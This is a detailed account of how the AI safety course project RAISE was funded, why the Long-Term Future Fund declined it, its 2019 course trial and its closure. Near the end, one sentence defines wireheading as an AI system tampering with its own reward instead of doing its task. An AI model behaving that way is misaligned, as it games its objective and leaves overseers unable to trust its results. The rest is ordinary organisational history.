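# How the AI safety course project RAISE was funded, and why the Long-Term Future Fund turned it down

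## What RAISE was and who paid for it

Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was a project to build an online course that would bring newcomers to research level in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. From 2017 to 2019 it ran on small donations, short-term funding from AI safety organisations and free lodging. The Long-Term Future Fund's reports for November 2018 and April 2019 list no grant to RAISE.

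Most of RAISE's support came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, and from the overlapping community around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. The Long-Term Future Fund (the Fund) pools donations, and a small committee of Fund managers recommends grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Each grant round includes applications, decisions and a published report. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, a seaside town in northern England, helped people working on EA projects by giving them free or cheap room and board.

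### The plan for a course

Toon Alfrink started the project while he was a bachelor's student. He announced it on LessWrong on 15 June 2017, in *Announcing AASAA*. The initials stood for Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia, a name the project later dropped. Alfrink wrote in *RAISE post-mortem* (November 2019) that he had begun with 10 to 15 hours a week to spare, no dedicated co-founder, little technical understanding of the field and no connections to funders.

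Alfrink thought AI safety lacked people more than money. Writing under the username toonalfrink, he estimated that the field had about 50 researchers and said he had met capable people who wanted to join them but couldn't. They had to learn each idea from the paper in which it first appeared, usually alone, with no assurance of a paid job at the end. He planned to produce an online course first and then use it to persuade universities to teach the subject. When a reader asked for evidence that the field was short of talent, he quoted a passage from November 2015 about funders who could not find enough skilled people, and acknowledged that it might be out of date.

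RAISE outlined its planned route for students on a LessWrong wiki page, *Road To AI Safety Excellence*. A student would read a popular essay on superintelligence, work through a series of articles on the necessary mathematics, and then take the course, with assignments that needed no human marker. A recruiter would look through students' answers to open problems to pick out the strongest students. The planned subjects included corrigibility (how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off), value learning (how a system could learn what people want) and how to prevent AI arms races.

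By then, the universities had become a possible later step. In 2018, a reader asked why RAISE wanted to help effective altruists change careers when it could make safety research easier for computer science PhD students. Alfrink answered that both approaches were valid, but academia needed at least five years to turn a school leaver into a useful researcher. He guessed that two years would be enough, and he thought reforming academia would take too much effort.

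### The appeal of 2018

RAISE asked the public for money in a LessWrong post titled *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity*, probably in March 2018. RAISE dated the post to nine months after the brainstorm that began the project. Toon, Veerle and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Soon*, posted shortly before 4 May 2018, that RAISE had "doubled down" on its mission about six weeks earlier.

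Volunteers had done nearly all the work up to that point. They met in a study group, gathered the papers on corrigibility, and turned them into summaries, mind maps and finally lecture scripts. RAISE counted 9 summaries, 4 mind maps, 12 scripts and 4 recorded presentations of papers. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had agreed to give the lectures, and a company that taught statistics online let RAISE use its software for free. One prototype lesson was ready, and a reader found it a decent introduction to "The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The lesson improved that reader's opinion of the project.

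But volunteers kept leaving. More than 80 people signed up in the early period, Alfrink wrote in *RAISE post-mortem*, and most did not show up consistently. None had a contract committing them to the work. The organisers spent their time finding replacements, couldn't plan because they couldn't predict the study group's size, and had trouble checking quality because it takes a while to find out how good someone's work is.

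The work was also slow. Each volunteer gave about 4 hours a week, and at that rate the prototype lesson had taken roughly three months. RAISE expected to speed up, since it had already done about 60% of the work for six or seven more lessons, but it still estimated another six months to finish the material on corrigibility and more than five years to cover all of AI safety. It wanted paid staff so that it could finish one unit every three months and the whole course within two years.

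RAISE set two targets of $30,000 each, the first to cover the coming year. It gave most of the staff costs as fractions of a full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time:

| | First $30,000 | Second $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Content developer | 2/5 FTE | a further 1/5 FTE |
| Software developer | 1/5 FTE | a further 1/5 FTE |
| Management | one person, no fraction given | 3/5 FTE |
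| Robert Miles's lectures | paid, no sum given | – |
| Animator and editor | – | 1/5 FTE |
| Miscellaneous | $2,400 | $1,200 |

The post doesn't state wages, but the second target implies a rate. Without the $1,200 for miscellaneous spending, $28,800 remains for staff time equal to 6/5 of a full-time position, or $24,000 for a full-time year. (This assumes that the second target was to cover the whole 3/5 for management.) At the same rate, the two developers in the first budget would cost $14,400, leaving $13,200 for Miles and the one manager. These are very low salaries, particularly for a software developer. Even with both targets met, the organisation would have been part-time, with the person responsible for the content working three days a week.

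RAISE added that returns would not start to diminish until "well beyond" $200,000. Its itemised plan stops at $60,000, so donors had little to check this against. At $24,000 each, $200,000 would have paid about eight people full time, whereas the project had so far run on volunteers. RAISE did have larger ambitions to spend money on. It described its ultimate vision as a campus, and suggested a central hub for study groups, an agency to measure research talent, and a partnership with the EA Hotel to house the best students.

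According to the wiki page hosted on LessWrong, volunteers and capital were "largely in place". This is odd because the only dated part of the page, a task list, is from 31 January 2018, less than two months before the probable date of the appeal. Perhaps RAISE meant that it had enough to make a first unit. The same page advertised an unfilled paid job for a content developer working at least two full days a week.

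### Who gave

In comments under the appeal, one reader said they had donated and another said a donation was on the way, but neither gave an amount. A LessWrong moderator moved the post off the front page under a rule against organisational announcements there, so it may have reached fewer people than RAISE hoped. The moderators thought such posts could still do well on personal blogs.

Larger sums came from institutions. In *RAISE post-mortem*, Alfrink mentioned occasional funds from "a couple of prominent AIS [AI safety] organizations" that thought the project could be valuable, at least in expectation. He did not name them. He referred separately to "experimental funding" from a major research organisation, presumably one of the same two, that had asked him not to identify it. He also thanked twenty people by name for time, effort "and/or funding", without specifying which of them gave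 money.

No total for RAISE's income has come to light, and public donation lists are of limited use for a project like this one. The best known in EA circles, the Donations List Website, tracks only public donations and adds them with a delay, according to one of its contributors in a discussion under *Out of runway*, a fundraising post by the EA Hotel (2019). A private gift, or a small grant that an organisation chose not to announce, would not appear there.

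### One wage and two months' money

According to *RAISE post-mortem*, the funding could sustain about 1 FTE at a relatively low wage, and RAISE never had enough money to keep going for more than two months. Alfrink gave no dollar amounts, but they can be estimated from the 2018 budget. If RAISE paid about the $24,000 a year that the budget implied, its funding was below its first target, and two months of funding was about $4,000.

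The constant search for the next payment took Alfrink's attention away from the course. RAISE could pay someone to write lessons, but Alfrink wrote that he spent nearly all his time on overhead while others created the content, and that he did not have time to review much of it. The appeal had listed better quality control as one of the main reasons to donate.

All of this comes from one man's memory, written down some months after he had stopped. He knew how many people he was paying and how close the project was to running out of money, and there is little reason to think he distorted a story that doesn't flatter him. Only his funders could say why they gave, and why they gave so little at a time. We also can't tell from his account whether funding secured further ahead would have produced a better course. It would have freed some of his time, but he says he also lacked experience and technical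 knowledge, which a grant does not directly supply.

### The EA Hotel and the launch

About a year into the project, Alfrink worked around the shortage of cash by moving to the EA Hotel and starting a content development team there. RAISE grew to about four full-time equivalents, and he wrote in *RAISE post-mortem* that production "shot up".

Greg Colbourn set up the EA Hotel, buying the building with the proceeds of cryptocurrency investments. *The story*, the first post of the hotel's fundraising series in January 2019, says that residents received a free room, meals and housekeeping, plus a stipend. The hotel budgeted £6,000 per resident per year and spent around £10,000 a month with about 20 residents.

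Later figures support that budget. In *Concrete outputs after 10 months*, the EA Hotel (2019) reported total costs of about £66,500 up to 30 March 2019, excluding the £132,000 building. This covered about 4,000 person-days of residence, at under £17 per person per day, or just over £6,000 a year. Residents had contributed about £7,600 of the total.

The hotel's support was a large subsidy for RAISE. Room and board for all four full-time equivalents for a year would have cost about £24,000, or roughly $31,000 at the exchange rate of the time, slightly more than either target in the 2018 appeal. RAISE received this support in kind and didn't have to raise the money month by month, although it did put some of its own limited funds into the hotel. The EA Hotel credited itself with nearly the entire online course. Alfrink's account agrees, but the two accounts are not independent, because by the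 spring of 2019 he was also the hotel's manager.

On 26 February 2019 RAISE announced its minimum viable product (MVP), the first usable version of the course, which it would release in order to test it on students. There were two main tracks:

- Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from how they behave. RAISE distilled this track from research papers itself and planned one lesson a week for about ten weeks.
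- Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano for building capable AI in steps. A person works with the help of several copies of an AI assistant, developers train a new assistant to imitate what that team can do, and the cycle repeats. RAISE largely adapted this track from Christiano's own LessWrong posts and planned to finish it in four weeks.

RAISE advised students to set aside a full day a week for each track. It kept to its timetable fairly well. According to its list of posts, it published eight IRL lessons between 4 March and 22 April and finished publishing the IDA material on 28 March.

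A third track covered prerequisites. Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built and abandoned a first version in 2015, and they teamed up with RAISE in 2018 to revive it. The course pointed students to textbook chapters and gave them exercises to check what they had learned. The subjects in RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* were mostly set theory, computability theory and logic, which suited the approach to safety research taken by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. RAISE published seven levels, then worked from August 2018 on making them easier to use.

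The paid team wrote a different course from the one the early donors had read about. The volunteers had spent most of their first nine months on the corrigibility track, and RAISE had said in its 2018 appeal that the track was six months from completion, but corrigibility was not among the tracks RAISE announced for the MVP.

RAISE ended its launch post by thanking the EA Hotel, one of its sponsors, and suggesting that readers who liked the work donate to the hotel. At the end of March the hotel said it was very low on funds and would be short about £4,000 a month from July onward. The Long-Term Future Fund, which also declined a request from RAISE, turned down the hotel's application in its April 2019 round.

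## What the Long-Term Future Fund decided in 2018 and 2019

### November 2018

The Fund paid out $95,500 in its November 2018 round, none of it to RAISE. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), its report on the round, the money went to five recipients:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $40,000 | Its research on AI safety |
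| Jan Kulveit | $21,000 | Second year of a summer school on AI safety |
| Ozzie Gooen | $20,000 | An online community of forecasters |
| Ought | $10,000 | A nonprofit that tries out AI safety ideas in practical applications |
| Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco | about $4,500 | An informal AI safety meeting at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference |

The managers had about $120,000 available and left roughly $24,500 unspent. More than 50 smaller projects had applied, and the managers would have liked to give them about $250,000 in total, but gave them $45,500. The managers said this was because they wanted to finish before the season when most donors give, so they ran a very short application process and didn't have time to evaluate many applications that looked promising. They said they might invite some applicants to try again.

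Time was only part of the reason for the gap. The fund had $120,000 available for $250,000 of requests, and the managers gave $50,000 of the money they spent to two established organisations. They thought one of these, Ought, had more trouble finding staff than money, but they funded it partly to show what sort of organisation they were likely to support.

Robert Miles, RAISE's lecturer, had asked the Fund for money to make videos with RAISE. Oliver Habryka, one of the five Fund managers, said in April 2019 that Miles had made this request in the previous round, which was in November 2018. Miles is not among that round's recipients. The managers may have rejected his request on its merits or run out of time to look at it, but they published no explanation.

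Alfrink thought time was the general problem. In March 2019 he posted *EA is vetting-constrained*, anonymously at first because he didn't want to endanger the projects he worked on. He later revealed that he had written it and referred to his time "doing RAISE". He suspected that grantmakers often held back from new organisations because they had too few people to examine them. The November round is decent evidence for this, since the managers admitted as much.

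### The April 2019 round

The Fund had far more money by the next round. After about a month of applications, it received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and the managers reopened applications for two more weeks. The Fund then recommended $923,150 for 23 of nearly 100 applicants (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), but RAISE was not one of the 23.

RAISE's first yearly target of $30,000 was about 3% of this total. Even without the donation, it would have been about 14% of the remaining $208,000. It was also an ordinary sum for the round. Three organisations received $250,000 in total: MIRI, Ought and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. The other 20 grants averaged just under $34,000 and went mostly to individuals and small projects.

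Habryka explained in the discussion under the recommendations that each manager scored applications from −5 to +5. The managers held video meetings about every application that at least one of them liked, then interviewed some applicants and contacted references. Some managers thought this process favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good over projects that anyone was excited about. So they also tried letting each manager allocate 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless another manager vetoed the choice. The two methods produced almost the same list.

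The 15% share came to about $138,000, more than four times the cost of RAISE's first year. A single enthusiastic manager could therefore have funded that year if nobody objected.

The recommendations still needed approval from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which made the payments. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), CEA paid 21 of the 23 grants, totaling $875,150, including one to Miles. Private donors funded the other two, which were $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout and $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give a Harry Potter fan novel to winners of mathematics olympiads.

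### Miles's grant and the doubts about RAISE

Miles had applied again, this time to make his own videos. He wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real research field with hard open problems, and to give people in the field explanations they could share. The Fund recommended a grant of $39,000. Habryka wrote the explanation for this grant, a task that generally went to the manager most excited about it.

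Habryka thought video was a good way to explain ideas, and Miles was the only person he knew in this area who had worked seriously at getting better at it. The videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for Computerphile, a computer science channel, often passed 100,000.

He also noted that Miles presented AI safety to that audience as a technical problem and kept it out of politics. Miles talked to researchers about which concepts needed better explanations, and he tried to interest future researchers even if that meant fewer viewers. Since no other skilled person in the community was making videos full time, Miles could also help existing organisations explain their work, as he had already begun to do.

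Habryka brought up RAISE only at the end. He recalled Miles's earlier request and wrote that he did not, at the time, think working with RAISE was "the best use of Rob's talent", and that he was "skeptical of the product RAISE is currently trying to develop". He thought Miles should concentrate on his own videos and on helping other organisations.

The point about Miles's talent would hold even if RAISE's course was fairly good. A course that took a full day a week would not have drawn 20,000 students. But someone who finished it would presumably learn far more than someone who watched a ten-minute video, and Habryka did not weigh depth against reach. His doubt about the product was more serious for RAISE, but he gave no reasons for it in April. That September, in a discussion titled *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, he pointed mainly to the team's lack of research experience.

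Habryka nevertheless wanted Miles to feel free to keep working on RAISE if he thought that was the most valuable project, and the grant did not tie Miles to any particular organisation. If he had continued, RAISE might not have had to pay for his lectures, but it would still have had to pay the people who wrote the lessons.

Habryka also published doubts about many projects that he did fund. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a PhD student, while expecting Turner's line of research to make little progress on the core problems. He recommended $150,000 for CFAR while worrying that it had lost too many of its best staff. In *August 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund's report on the following round, he warned readers that he had many criticisms of almost every project the Fund supported but still thought highly of the grants.

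So Habryka's scepticism did not automatically rule a project out. He wrote that he would probably not have recommended Turner's grant, or at least not one so large, if other researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. We don't know whether anyone vouched for RAISE in this way. He also had only one of the five votes, and he stressed in the discussion that his feedback to applicants gave his own view, not the whole committee's.

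### RAISE's own request

RAISE also asked the Fund for money directly, and the Fund declined. Alfrink mentioned the refusal in *RAISE post-mortem* but didn't give the round or the amount. The refusal most likely came in the April 2019 round. Alfrink placed it after the launch of the course, which RAISE had announced in late February 2019, so it wasn't in the November 2018 round. The Fund didn't invite applications for the round after April until June, the month RAISE stopped, and it dated that round's payout 31 August. The remaining possibility is that the Fund answered RAISE outside its regular rounds.

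If April is right, the managers had very little of the finished course to judge, because the Fund dated the April payout 21 March, less than three weeks after RAISE published its first lesson on inverse reinforcement learning.

The Fund never publicly confirmed the request. Apart from Habryka's remarks about Miles, RAISE comes up only once on the page with the April recommendations and the discussion below them, when Greg Colbourn of the EA Hotel mentioned that his interim manager, Toon, "also runs RAISE". When a reader asked for a list of the runners-up, Habryka replied that he wasn't comfortable naming unsuccessful applicants without checking with them first. He offered public feedback to any applicant who asked for it in the discussion. RAISE was not among the several who asked.

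The EA Hotel did let Habryka publish his feedback, which gives some idea of how the fund might have explained its decision on RAISE. He found the hotel broadly promising because it could serve as a cheap safety net for people trying risky projects. But he worried that its young and dedicated residents would be easy targets for anyone seeking to influence them, and that Colbourn did not want to run it himself. He expected to recommend a grant in a later round and was inclined to cover the hotel's costs for a year, which would also have helped RAISE. But the hotel was not among the recipients in August.

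For everyone else, Habryka offered only a general list of reasons for turning applications down:

- He could not assess the applicant without spending more time than he had.
- The project might do harm in ways the applicant had not considered.
- The project had little to do with effective altruism.
- He could not understand what the applicant planned to do.
- He expected the plan to fail, often because it was very ambitious for the resources behind it or because the applicant's earlier work was not good enough.
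- The applicant wanted less than the Fund's minimum grant of $10,000.

RAISE's two-year plan was ambitious for a part-time staff, but Habryka did not connect any item on the list to RAISE. Lack of time seems a poor explanation here. He estimated that assessing an unfamiliar applicant took at least five extra hours, and often ten, but by April he already knew enough about RAISE to have an opinion of its product. Alfrink may have been wrong about why this grantmaker turned him down, even if he was right about grantmakers in general.

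The managers didn't necessarily think a rejected project was bad. Habryka said that every round had many unfunded applications that could compete with the weakest ones he funded. The fund didn't publish scores, so it is impossible to tell whether RAISE narrowly missed getting a grant or was never close.

### The training projects that got money

The Fund was willing to pay for training newcomers. Its managers wrote in November 2018 that "well-run education efforts of this kind are valuable", and they gave Kulveit's summer school the full $21,000 he had requested. By well run, they meant having good intellectual content, participants and logistics. They based their assessment on the previous year's school, using public materials and what some of them knew privately about the participants. They judged the meeting at NeurIPS on similar grounds, as they had dealt with some of its organisers and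 thought well of the organisations taking part.

In April 2019 the Fund gave $25,000 to Johannes Heidecke for the third AI Safety Camp. Participants worked in groups on research questions, for several weeks online and then for nine days in person near Madrid. Heidecke made almost the same case for the camp that Alfrink had made for RAISE, and added that established researchers had no time to supervise many newcomers. Heidecke had also helped RAISE, and Alfrink later thanked him by name.

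Habryka had heard good things from people who had attended earlier camps. He liked the camp's emphasis on rigorous reasoning and clear explanations, and he thought Europe offered too few ways into the field. But he was not sure he had seen significant results from the earlier camps, and said he might have missed them because he had fewer European contacts than before.

He also had several worries:

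- Conflict between participants had spoiled earlier camps for many of them, and a worse conflict could do serious damage.
- People who didn't get on with the organisers would need another way into the field.
- The camp might become the main centre for AI safety in Europe, so a poor one could cause problems for years.

Nicole Ross, who worked on a separate CEA grant programme, added that very talented people might come away with a low opinion of the field, and that any residential event carried a risk of harm such as sexual harassment. Habryka still thought the grant was a good bet because the camp cost little compared with the benefits he expected.

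The camp therefore got its money without proving that it produced researchers. Unlike RAISE, it had completed two runs, so Habryka could talk to people who had attended, and Heidecke could show him research summaries and participants' feedback. Nobody had yet finished RAISE's new course when the managers made their April decisions.

The camp also had newcomers start on a research question straight away, while RAISE left open problems until the end of its route. Habryka's write-up on Turner suggests that he preferred the camp's order. He admired Turner for working through textbooks and asking for public feedback, but also for tackling important problems long before covering all the recommended mathematics, and he wanted many others to follow that path. Habryka did not draw the comparison with RAISE himself, but a course with a long list of prerequisites did not obviously fit that view.

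Habryka had wanted to talk much more with the camp's organisers before he recommended a renewal. The Fund gave the camp another $41,000 in August, and in November it added $29,000 for a fifth camp (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). These grants brought the camps' total to $95,000 within a year, about three times what RAISE had hoped to raise for its first year.

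## The April 2019 course trial and the end of RAISE

### The trial

RAISE tried out its course on students in April 2019, and the result was not positive. In a plan published that June, it blamed the design of the trial. There were few participants, and the wide variation in their results could have hidden any pattern. RAISE also tested students' knowledge only after the lessons. It wrote that it should clearly have tested them beforehand too, but that a funder's one-month deadline had made this almost impossible.

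RAISE originally planned to evaluate the course by interviewing students. When it launched the course in February, it invited volunteers to join a panel that it would guide through the lessons and interview in depth, mainly about where they were most confused. Such interviews can help an author fix a bad lesson even with only five students. They are less useful for proving to a funder that students have learned something, which may be why RAISE gave a test instead.

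The course wasn't finished when the trial began. The list of posts by RAISE shows that four of the eight lessons on inverse reinforcement learning came out in April, the last of them on the 22nd. Someone who started at the beginning of April and followed RAISE's advice to study one day a week would have had about four days for each track. Other students had presumably started in March, so it was too late to test what they had known beforehand.

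RAISE doesn't seem to have published the number of participants, the questions or any scores. It also didn't say which tracks it tested, or whether it compared its students with people who hadn't taken the course. So outsiders can't check its explanation, though it is plausible.

Suppose four students take a course and then score 35, 50, 70 and 85 out of 100 on a test. The table gives two sets of scores they might have got before the course (all the numbers are invented):

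| Student | Score after the course | Score before, if the course is useless | Score before, if the course is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 37 | 23 |
| B | 50 | 48 | 32 |
| C | 70 | 71 | 55 |
| D | 85 | 84 | 70 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 45 |

The useful course adds 15 points on average and the useless one adds nothing, but the final scores are the same. A teacher who saw only the final scores could not tell which course the students had taken. With the earlier scores as well, the teacher could see how much each student had improved, and the difference between the courses would be obvious even with four students.

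Adding a second group that hadn't taken the course would help, but not much. Scores in this example vary so widely that the averages of two groups of four would differ by 15 points or more about a third of the time by luck alone. The teacher would need roughly 35 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gain at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With four in each group, the chance would be about one in eight. So someone who thought the course had a 50% chance of being useful should lower that only to about 48% if a trial this small found no significant gain.

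If RAISE's trial was anything like this, the result was very weak evidence against the course and no evidence for it. After almost two years, RAISE still couldn't show that anyone had learned anything.

RAISE learned that it knew very little about how much people were using the course. It mostly blamed its lesson software, which was not yet mature enough to collect that data. It wrote that if it kept building the course, its first priority should be a way to see exactly how students were progressing through the lessons.

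### Two refusals

Before the launch, Alfrink thought the best way to get money was to make a good course and let it "advocate for itself". He wrote in *RAISE post-mortem* that after the launch he could no longer dismiss a negative signal so easily. The unnamed research organisation then ended its experimental funding of RAISE, and the Long-Term Future Fund declined his grant request. From these two signals, he concluded that the AI safety establishment did not think the project was worth funding.

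In its June plan, RAISE called the Fund's refusal especially meaningful because the Fund did not seem to be short of money. That inference is reasonable if the refusal came in the April round. But the managers would then have seen very little of the course, so Alfrink may have overestimated how much the refusal reflected their opinion of the finished product.

The research organisation had presumably seen more of RAISE, since it had already been paying for it, but it published no reasons for stopping. Alfrink added some detail in December 2021, in a comment under *EA is vetting-constrained*. He wrote that one person was funding RAISE near the end, and that about once a month the two of them talked for an hour about whether the funding should continue. The funder eventually stopped believing that RAISE was a good investment and ended the payments. Alfrink said this finally gave him the information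 he needed to decide to quit, and he didn't know how much longer he would have gone on otherwise.

He did not say whether this person represented the unnamed organisation, and RAISE did not say which funder had set the one-month deadline for the trial. All three could plausibly be the same, because a funder who reviewed the project every month might well ask for results within a month, and might stop paying if they were poor. But this is only an inference, since RAISE had more than one funder and neither account connects the trial to the end of the organisation's support.

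Alfrink's opinion of this kind of funding changed. In *RAISE post-mortem* he advised founders to arrange long periods in which they didn't have to worry about money. By 2021 he was recommending that grantmakers make a first grant generous but short, talk to the recipient at the end of each period, and stop paying as soon as they no longer believed in the project. This was close to what he had experienced himself.

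The two pieces of advice are hard to combine, and RAISE's history supports both. Alfrink learned clearly where he stood from the monthly conversations. But RAISE said that a funder's one-month deadline left it almost no chance to test students before the lessons. It had already written in June 2019 that its short runway may have been healthy because it brought quick feedback, but had forced it into unwanted sacrifices.

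### The plan of June 2019

After the refusals, Alfrink asked one of the Fund's managers what version of RAISE he would fund. According to the June plan, the manager thought that improving the route into AI safety research was important but hard. He saw an online course as just the first idea that sounded good, and thought it would be lucky if it worked. He said someone should think about the broader problem first.

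RAISE decided that it had been wrong to assume it needed concrete results to be taken seriously. On 3 June 2019 it announced that it would spend the next year as a consultancy on AI safety education. It thought effective altruism lacked a layer of management, with many people starting projects and few coordinating them. It had counted 30 organisations involved in AI safety, some of which didn't know the others existed.

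The consultancy would advise grantmakers on how to invest in training researchers, and advise students on how to learn quickly and test themselves. It would also suggest projects to entrepreneurs, help research organisations recruit, and publish articles and wiki pages. RAISE wanted to hire one or two people for this. They could live at the EA Hotel for free, but RAISE could not promise them a salary.

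RAISE also said that if money had been no problem, it would have started by spending six months studying research on education, asking AI safety organisations what they wanted in employees, looking for patterns in the careers of existing researchers and talking to grantmakers. It believed this was more or less what the manager had recommended.

Oliver Habryka replied that he was very likely the funder in question and that the plan did not summarise his views well. He had recommended that RAISE try to work out for itself what needs to happen for AI risk to go well, and he wrote that telling other people what needed to happen was almost the exact opposite. One of his biggest worries had been that RAISE was telling people what to learn before it understood the problems itself. He thought the new plan was possibly worse than the old ones because giving directions would be RAISE's whole job.

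RAISE had understood part of the advice, since it agreed with Habryka that it should stop and think before producing anything else. But RAISE proposed to study the organisations and people in the field, whereas Habryka wanted it to study the problem they were trying to solve. RAISE could interview all 30 organisations and still have no opinion of its own about which research would make AI safer.

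Habryka also argued more generally, partly by quoting other LessWrong writers, that people who can't make progress on a technical problem often turn to coordinating those who can, because they feel they already understand how people work. In this view, coordination takes just as much specialist knowledge, and every failed attempt to rally people around a new scheme makes it harder for the next person to try.

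Other readers, including Ruby and Ryan Carey, also criticised the plan. One reader copied it into a shared document to comment on it in detail, found several parts ill-considered, and thought RAISE should have asked for more feedback before publishing.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, also questioned Habryka's advice. He doubted that anyone, even people who had thought about it for years, knew what had to happen for AI risk to go well, and he asked whether Habryka expected RAISE to find out. Habryka answered that he mostly wanted the team to think about it more than they had, which would probably include learning the best existing ideas from others. His criticism was more about the team's intentions, and he distinguished between being curious about how to make progress and trying to look as if one is working on the problem.

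Wei Dai replied that in that case the advice could backfire. A team that wanted to look busy could just as easily pretend to be thinking deeply about AI risk, and this would be harder to detect because there is no quick way to check whether someone's picture of the future is any good. He suggested giving the team concrete short-term projects instead. His objection is a good one, because a course at least has students, and a better trial could have found out whether they had learned anything.

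RAISE then noted on the plan that it had received sizable criticism and was being revised. RAISE lists no revised plan among its posts. Its next post, six weeks later, announced the end of the project.

### The offer of a personal grant

Alfrink described the conversation differently in *RAISE post-mortem*. He wrote that the people he spoke to agreed strongly with RAISE's vision but thought its core product "wasn't coming together" well enough to justify more work. The June plan had reported a strategic objection, that RAISE had picked a project before it understood what the field needed. The manager could easily have raised both that objection and the later one about the quality of the course.

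*RAISE post-mortem* also says that Alfrink was tentatively offered a personal grant, provided he used it to step back and think hard about what AI safety needed. The June plan did not mention this offer. Alfrink declined it for what he called career-strategic reasons. He did not give the amount or say whether the whole Fund had agreed to the offer or only one manager had suggested it.

The offer fits Habryka's description of his advice much better than the consultancy does, because it was money for one person to think, with no organisation to run and no recommendations to publish. It would not have saved the course or paid the people writing it, but it shows that at least one grantmaker was willing to consider paying Alfrink after turning down his project.

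### Why RAISE closed

RAISE stopped operating in June. On 17 July 2019 it announced that it had discontinued all its projects "after reflecting on recent criticism". It didn't say whose criticism, but it most likely meant the replies to the June plan. Alfrink later gave three reasons for stopping in *RAISE post-mortem*: he had run out of money to continue, he had come to think RAISE was less important than he had believed, and he was quite tired. The second reason came partly from a conversation with an insider, who said the field needed better research more than it needed more researchers.

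RAISE's own statements suggest that the trial result was not why it shut down. In June, after it knew the result, RAISE blamed the design of the test and announced plans for another year. *RAISE post-mortem* doesn't mention the trial. But by September, Chris Leong had written in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE* that the project shut down because its study "didn't show any significant improvement". He didn't give a source, though he was better placed to know than most people, because he had stayed at the EA Hotel and read RAISE's course material there, according to a later EA Hotel fundraising post.

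The trial may still have contributed indirectly to RAISE running out of money. If the funder who set the deadline was also the one who stopped paying, a poor result could have been one reason they stopped, even though Alfrink had good reasons not to take the result seriously.

Running out of money was probably not enough to close RAISE by itself either. The team had been close to running out for two years and had always continued. It also still had housing at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where Davide Zagami, who had written lessons on inverse reinforcement learning, logic and set theory, stayed after the project ended. He took part in an AI Safety Camp, co-wrote a workshop paper on wireheading (when an AI system tampers with its own reward instead of doing its task) and later studied machine learning. RAISE could have kept a small unpaid team in Blackpool, and it was still recruiting for one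 in early June.

By the end of that month, Alfrink no longer believed the work was worth it. He had accepted poor funding for a course he thought the field badly needed. Then, within a few months, two funders turned him down and readers rejected his replacement plan, and he no longer had a project he was willing to stay poor for. His refusal of the personal grant, which might have given him an income, supports this reading. He left and took a job as a software developer at a Dutch public-sector bank.

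RAISE left its lessons online and offered them to anyone who wanted to reuse them or continue the work. It had put only 13 of the 20 levels planned for the mathematics course's main path on its platform, so it published the entire curriculum as a single long post. It warned readers that the material would not help them with machine learning.

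## Why grantmakers doubted RAISE, and the founder's answer

On 4 September 2019, about three months after RAISE stopped, Chris Leong asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why some people had been sceptical of the project's goal as well as its results. He suggested they might have worried that the field would grow too fast, that anyone able to contribute wouldn't need a course, or that RAISE had picked the wrong topics. Four people gave their reasons in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, but only one of them, Oliver Habryka, was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund.

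All four already knew that RAISE had failed, and people easily remember having doubted a project once it fails. Only a commenter called Larks cited notes from the time, but Habryka had recorded his doubts before RAISE closed, in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report and in June. So the thread is good evidence of which objections informed people held, but we can't tell from it how much any objection influenced the Fund managers' decision.

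### The team and its roadmap

Habryka said he was sceptical mainly because nobody on the team seemed to have done any AI alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) or to have the technical background they were trying to teach. He thought this led them to choose "the obvious things to teach" over the useful ones. He had a broadly positive impression of Alfrink and thought the project had promise, but he believed this team, like most people, lacked the skills to carry it out.

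RAISE tried to make up for this by asking AI safety researchers which topics to cover, and Alfrink wrote in *RAISE post-mortem* that they readily gave helpful advice. Inverse reinforcement learning and iterated amplification, the subjects of RAISE's two main tracks, both appeared in the 2021 curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a far more successful course that began in Cambridge. But that curriculum gave each subject only part of a week, while RAISE planned about ten weeks on inverse reinforcement learning alone, at a full day a week. A team with more research experience might have seen that newcomers needed an overview of the field first. This supports a milder version of Habryka's objection, that RAISE chose reasonable subjects but misjudged how much of each a beginner needed.

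Larks had noted that the team was inexperienced for such a difficult project and that its roadmap was "poorly calibrated". Larks gave no examples, but there is one in the comments under RAISE's 2018 appeal, *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity*. RAISE wanted money to finish the entire course within two years, yet it told a reader that it hadn't decided which subfield to cover after corrigibility and expected to know better once it had some practice. In 2019, however, it kept fairly well to its shorter timetable.

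Alfrink largely conceded the point. When a reader of *RAISE post-mortem* asked why the project had seemed like a good idea, he answered that he had been naive about the work involved. He had once assisted a professor who planned a whole course with his assistants the day before it began, though that course already had a syllabus and a well-understood subject. RAISE was also meant to start small, and each step in expanding it had seemed logical. He had also recently visited Berkeley, where people were discussing a prediction that the singularity, a point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, was only 15 years away, and he felt he had to do something.

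### What a course can teach

Peter McCluskey expected the most valuable contributions to AI safety to come from new paradigms, or from questions nobody had yet thought to ask, and he thought the necessary skills were hard to teach. He also had the impression that RAISE mostly aimed to produce typical researchers for MIRI, the research institute in Berkeley. He thought MIRI needed unusually good researchers and would gain little from someone struggling to become a typical one.

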